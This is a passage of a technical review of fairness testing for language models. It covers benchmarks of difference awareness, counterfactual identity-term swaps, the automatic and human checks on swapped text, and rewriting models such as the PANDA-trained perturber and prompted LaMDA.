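Most fairness tests cannot detect a model that treats groups alike when it should not. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume groups should always be treated the same. They think one reason is that it is easy to swap the group and check whether the output changes. They instead measure difference awareness, a model's ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently.

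The test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts. One question is about a clothing store that bans headwear. Under American law, the store may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab. Another question asks which group a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to. The answer is Reform Jews, and a model that always treated religion as irrelevant to hiring would get it wrong. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values. They ask which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, who should benefit from affirmative action, and who should avoid certain cultural practices.

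In each set, 1,000 questions require the model to distinguish between two groups and 1,000 require it to treat them alike. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes, and W the number on which it distinguishes when it should not. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000
contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever one group is the right answer, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 on contextual awareness. Guessing scores about one third on both.

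Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. After that instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

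Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the normative questions to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. These are GPT-5.6-Luna's results in per cent:

| Question set | Difference awareness, plain question | Told to be unbiased | Two-step prompt | All answers correct, plain question | All answers correct, two-step prompt |
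|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Harmful phrases | 27.1 | 8.9 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 4.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 2.1 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

Some questions in the set on harmful phrases are relevant to word swaps because they use asymmetric pairs. One gives the same joke about Africans and about Europeans and asks which version is more harmful. Judging by its overall accuracy, GPT-5.6-Luna was right in about 92% of the cases that called for no distinction, but it chose the expected answer in only 27.1% of the cases that called for one, which is worse than guessing. A tester who used this model with a plain question to find asymmetric pairs would therefore miss most of them.

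The two-step prompt helped with harmful assumptions and phrases, but it led the model to treat group membership as relevant in 96.7% of the affirmative action questions, when it should have done so in half. The scores imply that its accuracy on the questions that called for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%.

Scores on these questions can also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the small model Llama 3.2 3B on them with 22 prompt combinations. Its difference awareness on harmful phrases ranged from 0.015 to 0.444. A single score for a model of that size is therefore weak evidence unless the tester has tried several wordings.

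A low score also means something different in each kind of set. A model that answers that a store may ban a hijab is wrong about the law. If it answers that no extra efforts are needed to recruit Black management analysts, it contradicts a value that Wang and colleagues built into the question, and many people would agree with the answer. The researchers therefore advise users to choose the sets that match their own purposes and values, and generally not to average the scores. They did not include medical questions, so a good result would not show that a model can correctly decide when to order a pregnancy test.

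## Checking the swapped text

### Reading a sample

The easiest way to find faulty swaps is to read some of them. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* checked a random sample of 500 sentences that a word-list program had swapped for gender. It found errors in 22 of them, or 4.4%. Most were pronouns that did not match a name, as in "Onelki Garcia had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit". The program had changed "he" to "she" but had no counterpart for the baseball player's name.

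Another 500 sentences would have given a slightly different count. With p as the share of errors, n as the number of sentences and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from 2.9% to 6.6% here. A million swapped sentences would therefore contain somewhere between 29,000 and 66,000 errors.

The error rate for whole passages is higher. If a passage has 20 swapped sentences and each has a 4.4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or 59%. The real chance is probably lower, because errors about the same person tend to fall in the same passage. On the other hand, a reviewer who reads each sentence in isolation will miss a "she" that refers to a man named two sentences earlier.

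A sample can also miss rare errors. The word list in this project turns "feminism" into "masculism". If an entry like that spoils one sentence in a thousand, a sample of 500 sentences has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A tester should also read the word list, which would reveal the entry in minutes.

The 4.4% applies only to gender. The same researchers also swapped race, which they say was harder because racial terms and names have no one-to-one counterparts. The program instead picked a random replacement from another group's list. It replaced first names and surnames independently, which could turn "Jose Vazquez" into "Wei Banks". Its lists of names also include "Young" and "Washington", so "Young people in Washington" could become "Michael people in Nguyen". The researchers suggest that mismatched names may be one reason the race swaps did little to reduce bias.

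Swapping religion or disability terms causes different errors, such as "church" left in a sentence about Jews, or a descriptor that has to move after its noun. A tester therefore needs a separate sample for each kind of swap. If a reader finds no errors in n sentences, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so it takes about 300 error-free sentences to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

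### Comparing the grammar with a parser

A parser can check every text instead of a sample. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a test for intersectional bias, which is bias against a combination of characteristics such as race and gender. The program changes two identity terms at once, for example "black man" to "white woman", and then applies the following rule.

1. Split the original and the swapped text into sentences. If the numbers differ, reject the swap.
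2. For each pair of sentences, list the parts of speech in order and count the mismatches.
3. Do the same for the grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object.
4. Reject the swap if either count exceeds the difference in length between the two sentences.

The last step allows "man" to become "disabled man", which adds one word and causes one mismatch. If the original and swapped sentences are the same length, their parser labels must match exactly. The program therefore rejects a swap that puts "him" where the original has a possessive "her", because the parser labels the two pronouns differently.

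Souani and colleagues applied the rule to about 132 million swapped texts, made from film reviews and legal documents, and it rejected 97.58% of them. They conclude that most context-blind swaps produce invalid tests. But they count a text as invalid if it fails the rule, so the figure does not show how many of the rejected texts a reader would have accepted.

Some of the rejections must come from the length of the texts, since a single mismatch is enough to reject a whole text. If each altered sentence had a 90% chance of passing, a document with 35 of them would pass only 2.5% of the time. The rule also rejects some correct swaps, such as changing "she sings" to "they sing" with singular "they". Both have the same number of words, but standard English taggers label "sings" and "sing" differently.

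The researchers also scored samples with Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. Accepted texts averaged 79.50%, against 78.73% for their originals, and rejected texts averaged 73.40%, against 78.44% for theirs. The rejected texts scored only slightly worse, but that doesn't show how many of them were sound, because one wrong pronoun would hardly lower the score of a long legal document.

Among 16 models trained on the legal documents, rejected texts seem to have changed answers less often than accepted ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rejected texts mislead testers because they are broken. Rejected texts produced 7.6 million of the 8.4 million changed answers, or 91%, but made up nearly 98% of the whole collection. Souani and colleagues count all 7.6 million as false alarms. Length may again explain the lower rate, since a swapped word matters less in a longer text.

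The parser cannot detect a wrong meaning. "He" and "she" have the same part of speech, so the check would accept the sentence about Onelki Garcia, an example of the most common error in the hand audit. Souani and colleagues print several examples as hidden biases in GPT-3.5, including one from a review that calls *The Aristocats* "so funny and cute". Their program changed "cute" to "manly" as a swap of body type, although the word describes a cartoon. Another example changes "British moviegoers will recognise the fat one from Cannon and Ball" to "Pakistani moviegoers". Cannon and Ball were an English comedy duo, so the new sentence is much less plausible.

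The check is also slow. Generating the longer test texts (up to 4,096 tokens) took 21 days on a large server, and the parser comparison was the slowest part.

### Perplexity as a measure of quality

Language models offer a check that is at least sensitive to meaning, because they find "he has hot flashes because of menopause" less probable than the same sentence about a woman. Researchers often report perplexity as a measure of how fluent their swapped texts are. For a text of m tokens, it is

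perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)),

where each P is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it.

A text's perplexity does not always reflect its quality. Tokpo and Calders were surprised to find high perplexity in online comments written by people, and attributed it to typing and grammar mistakes. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) converts biographies into numerical representations and back into text. Even with no changes in between, the reconstructed biographies had lower perplexity than the originals, apparently because the process had simplified them. A swapping method can therefore get a better, lower score by making the text blander.

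Perplexity also depends on the group that a text mentions. *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of machine-written sentences about minority groups, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of sentences about each group. Sentences about Black people had the lowest average perplexity. Sentences about Latino people had the highest under one generation method, and sentences about women had the highest under another. A single perplexity cut-off would therefore remove more sentences about some groups than about others.

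The choice of scoring model also affects which sentences a perplexity filter discards. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured how adjusting a model to avoid toxic language affects its perplexity. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. If one sentence of each kind started at a perplexity of 50, they would end at 105 and 215, and a filter with a limit of 150 would discard only the one that mentions a minority.

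### The likelihood filter

Instead of setting a fixed limit, a filter can compare each swapped text with its original. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, keep a swapped text x′ only if

P(x′) ≥ P(x),

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole text. As in the earlier version of this work, from 2020, the aim was to drop swaps that attach a stereotype to a group it is not usually about. The researchers were deliberately using the model's own stereotypes to recognise stereotyped text.

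They tried the method on about two million posts from Gab, a social network, that each named one of 77 groups. GPT-2 ranked the original term as the most probable in 2.9% of posts and, according to the 2020 version, in the top tenth in 13.9%. A random ranking would have put it first in between 1% and 2% of posts and in the top tenth in 10%. GPT-2 was therefore only slightly better than chance at ranking the writer's word near the top, which suggests that the context of a post often has little influence on the order.

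Three of the researchers then tested the filter against their own judgement. They took 500 posts in which the original term had ranked first, removed the term, and tried to pick it from four choices. They were right 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This confirms that the target can often be inferred from the rest of such posts, but it does not show that swaps that pass the filter are valid.

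The other task came closer to that question. For each of 250 sentences, the annotators chose which of two possible swaps better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. They agreed with GPT-2's choice 63.07% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The task does not seem to have been too ambiguous to judge, because the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.71 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both choices were about equally common, any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the GPT-2 filter.

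The results in training were better. The researchers trained hate speech classifiers to score each post and its swapped versions alike, and tried different rules for choosing the swaps. They measured accuracy with F1 and fairness with a "score gap", where smaller is fairer. The gap is the difference in raw scores when the group changes in template sentences whose meaning depends only on an adjective.

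| Swaps used in training | Gab: F1 | Gab: score gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| All swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Swaps within the same category | 62.1 | 2.24 | 80.3 | 1.06 |
| Random words in place of the group | 66.5 | 1.24 | 80.6 | 0.99 |
| Swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

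The filter gave the smallest gap on both data sets without reducing accuracy. But replacing the group with random words also narrowed the gap, and on Gab it narrowed it much more than Garg and colleagues' rule in the second row. Random words cannot be valid counterparts, so some of the improvement must come from the training method rather than from choosing good swaps. These classifiers used BERT, a model from 2018, and current ones may respond differently.

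The evidence on stereotyped sentences is less clear. In the earlier version, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a fair classifier to score these sentences differently when the group changed, because their meaning changes too. In the 2021 version, they count a smaller difference as better. The difference on Gab fell from 2.22 to 0.75, which meets the later standard but fails the earlier one.

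### Why the filter treats groups unequally

Unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the filter accepts the swap in one direction and rejects it in the other. Whether two texts form a valid pair does not depend on which one is the original, so the filter cannot be a test of validity, although its results may be correlated with validity.

The filter usually accepts swaps from a less probable term to a more probable one. Smith and colleagues found that in the template "I love …", GPT-2 gave "Indian" one of the lowest perplexities among nationalities and "Korean" one of the highest. Both sentences are equally sound, but the filter would tend to accept a change from "Korean" to "Indian" and reject the reverse. In augmentation, this would add sentences about groups whose terms the model already rates as probable and leave out sentences about groups it rarely encounters.

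A clearer case is the template "… is a person", which is true of every group. Smith and colleagues tested it with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and found significant differences in likelihood for 59% of pairs of disability terms and 26% of pairs of age terms. None of these differences can reflect a fault in the sentence. The test does not measure their size, but the filter has no margin, so even a tiny difference is enough to reject a sentence.

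In HolisticBias, descriptors on nearly all the axes fall within a similar range of perplexity. The large gaps are between terms on the same axis, and they are wider in "I love …" and "I hate …" than in neutral introductions. A tester therefore cannot correct the problem by adjusting the perplexity limit for a whole axis, such as disability or religion.

Length adds to the bias. The filter compares the probability of the whole text, which falls with every extra token. Suppose the original has ten tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0, and the swapped version has twelve with an average of −2.8. The swapped version has a lower perplexity (16.4, against 20.1 for the original), but the filter rejects it because its total log-probability is also lower (−33.6, against −30). Length alone therefore puts descriptors such as "with a disability" at a disadvantage.

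The filter is also a poor choice for weakening stereotypes, because it can reject the sentences that augmentation is supposed to add. Lu and colleagues' language model slightly favoured "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. With that model, the filter would reject both "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse" if the two pronouns were equally likely to begin a sentence.

### Possible repairs

One repair is to subtract the effect of the term itself. For a swap from term a to term a′, the tester measures how much the log-probability changes in the real text, and how much it changes on average in neutral templates t, such as "I met a … person":

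D = [log P(x′) − log P(x)] − average of [log P(t with a′) − log P(t with a)].

As an example with invented values, suppose that replacing "Christian" with "Sikh" lowers the log-probability by 4.6 in neutral templates. In "My Christian neighbour invited us to dinner", the swap lowers it by 5.0, so D is −0.4. In "Christians go to church", the swap lowers it by 9.0, so D is −4.4. A limit of −2 would keep the first swap and reject the second, while the original filter would reject both. The limit needs checking against human judgement. Even this version would penalise true statements that run against a stereotype.

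Another option is to leave out the probability of the identity term and score only the other words. This works badly with a model such as GPT-2, which reads from left to right, because a term at the end of a sentence cannot affect the scores of the words before it.

A newer alternative filters swapped texts by the model's uncertainty about their meaning. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) has a model rephrase each swapped text several times and groups the rephrasings that mean the same thing. It then calculates semantic entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different meanings, and discards the texts with the highest values, for example the top 30%. Unusual wording affects this score less, because rephrasings with the same meaning belong to one group. But a model may also be less certain about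 people who rarely appear in its training data, and discarding a fixed 30% removes sound texts whenever fewer than 30% are faulty.

These scores are safest when used to decide which texts to read first. A tester can sort the swaps by how much the probability fell and have someone read the few hundred with the largest drops, without deleting any automatically. Counting how many swaps a filter keeps for each group also helps. If it keeps 60% of the swaps to "Christian" and 5% of those to "Sikh", the tester should read the rejected sentences before trusting the filter.

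### Having people judge the pairs

People can catch errors that the automatic checks miss, but only if they know what to look for. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four published benchmarks made of contrasting sentences, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose sentences came from paid online workers. It found that the benchmarks often failed to define what they were measuring, and it listed faults in the pairs. Some sentences had grammar mistakes or did not express a recognisable stereotype. Some pairs changed more than one thing or compared groups that were not comparable.

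A pair of the third kind might contain "an old Korean man" and "a young German man". Both phrases are good English, so a reader has to compare them to notice that the age has changed along with the nationality.

These faults carry over into later work. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took their stereotyped test sentences from StereoSet, so some of the differences they measured may come from badly made items. Smith and colleagues cite the audit as a reason for using templates, and note that workers often misunderstand instructions and that complete instructions are hard to write.

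Clear questions reduce the problem. At least two people should read each pair side by side, with enough of the surrounding text to identify everyone mentioned, and answer the following questions separately:

1. **Grammar.** Has the swap introduced a mistake that was not in the original? Check pronouns, articles, verb endings and the position of descriptors.
2. **Sense.** Does every changed word refer to a person in the intended group, and do names and pronouns agree throughout? Is the new text still plausible, and is the group the only thing that differs?
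3. **Correct answer.** What is the right answer or label for each text? Readers should write down both before they see the system's output, because a biased answer can look reasonable once someone has read it.

A pair that fails on grammar or sense needs to be repaired or removed. A pair that fails only on the third question can stay in a test if each text has its own correct answer, but it should not go into training data with a copied label. When readers disagree about the answer, the tester should record the disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote.

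## Using a rewriting model instead of a list

When a swapped text fails a reader's check, a word list can help repair it only if whoever wrote the list foresaw the problem. A rewriting model is a language model that produces the swapped version of a whole passage, so it can also change words that nobody listed. Fryer and colleagues used one to remove the reference to Judaism from the comment about "JPFO", or Jews for the Preservation of Firearms. The model replaced the acronym with "NRA" and the full name with "National Rifle Association", so the two still matched.

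A rewriting model can also leave a listed word alone when it has another meaning. Qian and colleagues warn that context-blind replacement can turn "the white pawn attacked the black bishop" into "the black pawn attacked the black bishop", an illegal move in chess. However, nobody knows in advance what a rewriting model will change.

### PANDA: rewrites by people

Qian and colleagues trained their rewriting model on PANDA, a data set of examples written by people. Over five months, 524 online workers rewrote 98,583 passages from novels, Wikipedia, film reviews and collections of test questions. The work had three stages, each done by a different worker.

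1. A worker marked the words that revealed someone's gender, race or age.
2. Another worker chose the group that each marked word indicated, such as "woman" or "child".
3. A third worker received one marked word and a target group, and rewrote the passage so that this person belonged to the target group. Everything else was to stay as close to the original as possible.

About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and race and age account for about 15% each.

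A sentence often has more than one good rewrite. For example, "Queen Victoria" could become "King Victor" or "King Jacob". When several workers rewrote the same sentence with the same marked word and target group, about 74% of their rewrites were identical to the most common version, and about 95% of the individual words matched.

People also make mistakes. Four experts audited 300 of the passages, two to each passage, and counted a fault if either expert reported it. They found incomplete or incorrect changes in 25.7% of the passages, and typing errors or unnatural wording in 18.0%. Another 44.7% contained a changed fact, which the method allows. One worker wrote "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". Another changed the book title *Invisible Victims* to "Invisible Young (18-44)", pasting in the label of the target group.

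These rates show that human rewrites are an imperfect standard, but they are not comparable with the 4.4% error rate in the earlier audit of list swaps, which covered only gender swaps in single sentences. The researchers also removed 43 examples that contained offensive new phrases, such as "black-trash" and "cherokee supremacy".

### How the trained model works

The trained model, which Qian and colleagues call the perturber, takes a text, one chosen word and a target group. In an example from Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022), the model rewrites "Women like to shop" as "Nonbinary people like to shop" when the chosen word is "women" and the target is "nonbinary/underspecified". For data with two parts, such as a question and a passage, the program joins them before rewriting so that a person gets the same new name in both.

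The perturber is a version of BART, an older language model, with 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Qian and colleagues compared its output with human rewrites that it had not seen in training, and did the same for the rule-based tools AugLy and TextFlint:

| Method | Overlap with human rewrite (BLEU, higher is better) | Word edits needed to match it (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
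| Perturber | 86.7 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 9.25 |

The perturber's output needed about a third fewer corrections than AugLy's. Its advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar text, because it had learned from the same group of workers who wrote the human versions and could imitate their habits. BLEU also gives every method a high score here, since even an unchanged copy of a passage would share most of its words with the human version.

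The perturber's published examples include both successes and errors. The human writer who changed an eleven-year-old's age to "eighteen" left the comparison with "most boys my age" unchanged. The perturber wrote "twenty" and changed "boys" to "men", which fits better. But it also wrote "A 'Asian Austin Powers'", an article error that a simple rule would have prevented. To make an "idealistic kid" a senior, it wrote "idealistic old man", which adds a gender that was not in the original, while the human writer chose "elder".

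The perturber also corrects capitalisation and spelling. It capitalised "i" and "march" in the sentence about the eleven-year-old. In the passage about Queen Victoria, it corrected the misspelling "schocking" but kept the "[sic]" after it, as the human writer had done. In a fairness test, a difference in score between the original and the counterfactual could then come from these corrections rather than the change of group.

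### FairBERTa

Qian and colleagues used the perturber to alter the training text of a language model, FairBERTa. They divided a collection of books and Wikipedia articles into stretches of 256 tokens. In each stretch with a suitable term, they picked one term and one target group at random and replaced the stretch with the perturber's version. They then compared FairBERTa with RoBERTa, a model of the same design, trained in the same way on the unaltered text:

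| Measure | RoBERTa, 3 GB of text | FairBERTa, 3 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias: share of descriptor pairs with different likelihoods | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Association tests showing significant bias, out of 32 | 13 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| CrowS-Pairs: preference for stereotyped sentences (ideal is 50%) | 56.1% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Average score on six language tasks | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |

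FairBERTa did better on two of the three bias measures and about as well on ordinary tasks. It did not improve on the third, CrowS-Pairs, where the larger FairBERTa's score for age went from 49.4%, which is near the ideal, to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that ages are difficult because people express them in many ways, often with numbers. CrowS-Pairs also has many faulty items, so its disagreement with the other measures is hard to interpret.

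The experiment is evidence that swapping identity terms in training text can reduce measured bias. It does not show that a rewriting model works better than a word list, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on swaps made with a list.

### Fairtuning and the fairscore

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so Qian and colleagues also tried altering only the smaller data sets used to adapt a finished model to a task. They call this fairtuning. To measure its effect, they used the flip rate, under the name "fairscore":

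fairscore = number of test texts whose predicted label changes after rewriting / number of test texts.

Despite the name, a lower fairscore is better. These are the averages over five tasks, calculated from the published score for each task:

| Model | Ordinary task data | Fairtuning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 5.7% | 3.3% |
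| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.8% | 2.9% |

Fairtuning lowered the average for every model. The mean reduction was 1.3 percentage points, although the paper reports 2.8% and some of its averages do not match its own task scores. Average task accuracy changed by less than one point.

Some of the task scores depend on very few texts. On the task of judging whether one text follows from another, fairtuning seemed to make the smaller RoBERTa worse, with the percentage of changed answers rising from 4.55% to 8.18%. Those percentages are consistent with 5 and 9 changed answers out of 110, a difference of four.

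The fairscore also favours fairtuned models because the perturber made both their training data and the test. A model could adapt to the perturber's wording without becoming less sensitive to identity terms in general. Testing with rewrites from people or another program would help separate the two effects.

The fairscore also assumes that a rewrite never changes the right answer. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if the perturber changes "aunt" to "uncle", the sentences become identical and the first implies the second. An expert checked 125 altered examples and agreed with the original label in 116. Five of the nine disagreements came from a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, where the rewriting had changed the meaning considerably. Some of the changed answers that the fairscore counts as unfair on that task may therefore have been correct.

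### A list against a prompted model

PANDA took hundreds of workers, but a large language model can rewrite text from a short instruction. Fryer and colleagues compared this approach with a word list in 2022, using comments that at least 90% of readers had judged non-toxic. Each method had to remove every reference to a given group while keeping the meaning and the correct label.

To build the list, the researchers found words typical of comments on each topic, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and gave most of the rest a fixed counterpart. For Islam, the counterparts came from Christianity. The rewriting model, a version of Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, received instructions such as "make this not about Muslims" and produced up to 16 versions of each comment. A program discarded versions that were too different from the original or still seemed to mention the group, then kept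 the remaining version most similar to the original. If none remained, the model tried again, up to five times.

Three of the researchers rated the results. Each pair received at least two ratings, and the third person settled disagreements. They asked whether the new text was fluent and consistent, whether it still referred to the group, whether it should keep its label, and how close it was to the original on a scale from 0 to 4:

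- 4 means that only the necessary words changed.
- 3 allows a similar or neutral replacement, such as "Christians" or "people" for "Muslims".
- 2 allows an additional edit or a change of meaning.
- 1 means that the text changed much more than necessary.
- 0 means that the two texts have nothing to do with each other.

A "good" pair had to pass the other three questions and score at least 2. The researchers began with 200 comments about Islam, and also tried simple deletion of the listed words and Polyjuice, an older rewriting model:

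| Method | Pairs rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good | Good, with a closeness of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Prompted model | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 39.3% |
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 4.9% |

The list was clearly better here. The prompted model wrote just as fluently but more often left a reference to Islam in the text. It also changed the original more, and over a third of its good pairs had a closeness below 3, compared with almost none of the list's. In one comment, the model changed "Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" to "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court". The new comment is coherent but about American politics, so a change in a classifier's score would be weak evidence of how the classifier treats Muslims.

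Fryer and colleagues give reasons not to generalise from this result. Islam may have been a favourable topic for the list, since most of its terms have an obvious Christian counterpart. Using the same counterpart every time also made the list look unusually good at keeping a comment consistent, but reduced variety. The raters were a small group of white researchers from Western countries. They were not told which method had produced a text, but the published list swaps are all in lower case, which could have revealed the method.

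On three other topics, the two methods scored about the same. The list produced good pairs for 50% of comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people (48.5% for the model), 35% of those about transgender people (36.4%) and 50% of those about Judaism (50.5%). But the list figures come from only 20 comments per topic. The 95% interval for 10 good pairs out of 20 runs from 30% to 70%, so either method could be much better than the other.

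The model may also have been capable of more than these figures suggest, because a large part of the problem was selecting among the 16 versions. Across the four topics, 200 of its rewrites failed the rating, but for 105 of those comments one of the researchers found a plausible version further down the ranking. Choosing these versions would have raised its success rate to about 75%.

Prompts also need testing, because the model can copy the subjects of the examples in them. In one prompt, the researchers used examples about transgender people, the last two about beauty pageants and a New Zealand weightlifter. The model's responses to 100 comments included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. These subjects disappeared when the researchers used general examples of rewriting instead.

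### Larger score changes

Fryer and colleagues then scored the good pairs with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. For the 200 comments about Islam, the score fell by an average of 0.08 after list substitution, 0.15 after the model's rewrite and 0.17 after deletion. They conclude that varied rewrites may reveal problems that a list misses. For example, if any mention of religion raises the classifier's score, replacing Islam with Christianity will not reveal this.

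However, a larger change alone does not make a better test. List substitution compared a comment about Muslims with one about Christians, while the other methods often compared a comment about religion with one that did not mention it. The three averages also come from different sets of comments, because each includes only good pairs.

The list did not always produce the smallest change. For comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, the average fall was 0.28 with the list and 0.25 with the model. For comments about transgender people, it was 0.15 with the list and 0.10 with the model. The list averages come from only 10 and 7 pairs, respectively, so the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance.

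### Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

Fryer and colleagues judged their own pairs, while Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked online workers. They collected 720 pairs of comments, 240 from each of three methods: Garg and colleagues' list, the language model GPT-3, and a style-transfer model that blanks out words linked to one group and fills the gaps with words for another. The swaps were between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people. Nine workers judged each pair, and these are the shares for which most of them said yes:

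| Method | Should a moderator treat both alike? | Did the group change correctly? | Did the other content stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 97.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Style transfer | 96.2% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3 | 93.7% | 89.5% | 87.9% |

The list again produced the cleanest edits, even though a program had already discarded GPT-3 and style-transfer pairs in which the group did not seem to have changed. But a list can only change comments that contain its terms, and a score based on finished pairs leaves out the comments the list could not change.

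Dorner and colleagues examined this limitation by training toxicity classifiers to label both comments in a pair the same way. A classifier trained on swaps of the 50 listed terms did so for 98.3% of new word-swap pairs, but only 86.3% of style-transfer pairs. One trained on style-transfer pairs did so for about 95% of both kinds, though its accuracy was about one point lower.

On pairs that people had judged to deserve equal treatment, training with a list of 50 terms gave consistent verdicts for 92.8%. Using the much larger HolisticBias list raised this to 95.8%, and combining list swaps with both kinds of model-written pairs gave 96.5%. The difference between the last two results is within the margin of error, so someone with a short list may gain more from extending it than from switching to a model.

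People accepted fewer pairs when the swaps could cross categories. In a random sample of 500 pairs from the larger pool, they judged that 78.8% deserved equal treatment. In one pair from the pool, "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" became a question to "You Hindus", which can sound mocking.

Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on about 5,500 human judgements to filter out pairs that people thought deserved different treatment. At its usual setting, it found only 28.6% of them. A stricter setting found 46.6% but also rejected 13.2% of the sound pairs. Filtering did not clearly improve training, partly because most of the pairs were already sound. The researchers advise against using their labels when the stakes are high, because the workers who judged the pairs often disagreed and were neither experts in discrimination law nor necessarily members of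 the affected groups.

### Current models

The models in these comparisons are now several generations old. Current models write more reliably, and researchers use them for much larger rewriting jobs, such as producing the four versions of each forum post in Sharma and colleagues' work. But a model that writes fluently may still change more than it was asked to.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical case that would lead to a different answer. One model validly changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms in a question about a drug dose. Another output reads "The patient has a 24-year-old woman instead of a man". The study's failure categories include changes that were "too dramatic" and changes that did not lead to the intended answer. These were not fairness swaps, but they show that telling a model to change as little as possible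 is not enough on its own.

Görge and colleagues used a language model more narrowly. Their program first uses keywords and years to skip sentences that seem political or historical, so it would leave out the sentence about American women winning the vote in 1920. It then uses a word list to find an identity term, and in 80% of cases a language model chooses the replacement from the new group's list. In the other 20%, the program chooses from that list at random to keep the vocabulary varied. Finally, a language model checks the new sentence for grammatical and factual errors.

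In a sample of 100, people judged fewer than half of the plain list swaps correct, compared with more than 70% of those made with the model's help. The model-assisted method improved the balance between groups by less than 10%, probably in part because it leaves so many sentences unchanged.

Demir and colleagues used models to write their test prompts but not to make the swaps during training. The language model Kimi K2.5 found the main person in each prompt, then either changed the words for that person's race or gender, or added a short description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked that both versions sounded natural and could be answered.

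Each run requires at least 32,000 swaps during training, with 16 answers to each of two prompts at each of 1,000 steps. The researchers used fixed rules for these swaps because calling a language model each time would have been expensive and could have introduced further demographic changes. The rules still mishandle names and references to other people, but they are predictable. Applying them twice restores the original answer, an easy test that few rewriting models would pass.

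### Choosing between them, and combining them

A list is enough when the tester controls the sentences. A template such as "I am a … person" has no names or later pronouns to change, and someone can check every term once. A list also works well for a closed vocabulary, such as a form that records gender in a single field, and for high-volume swaps where occasional errors do little harm.

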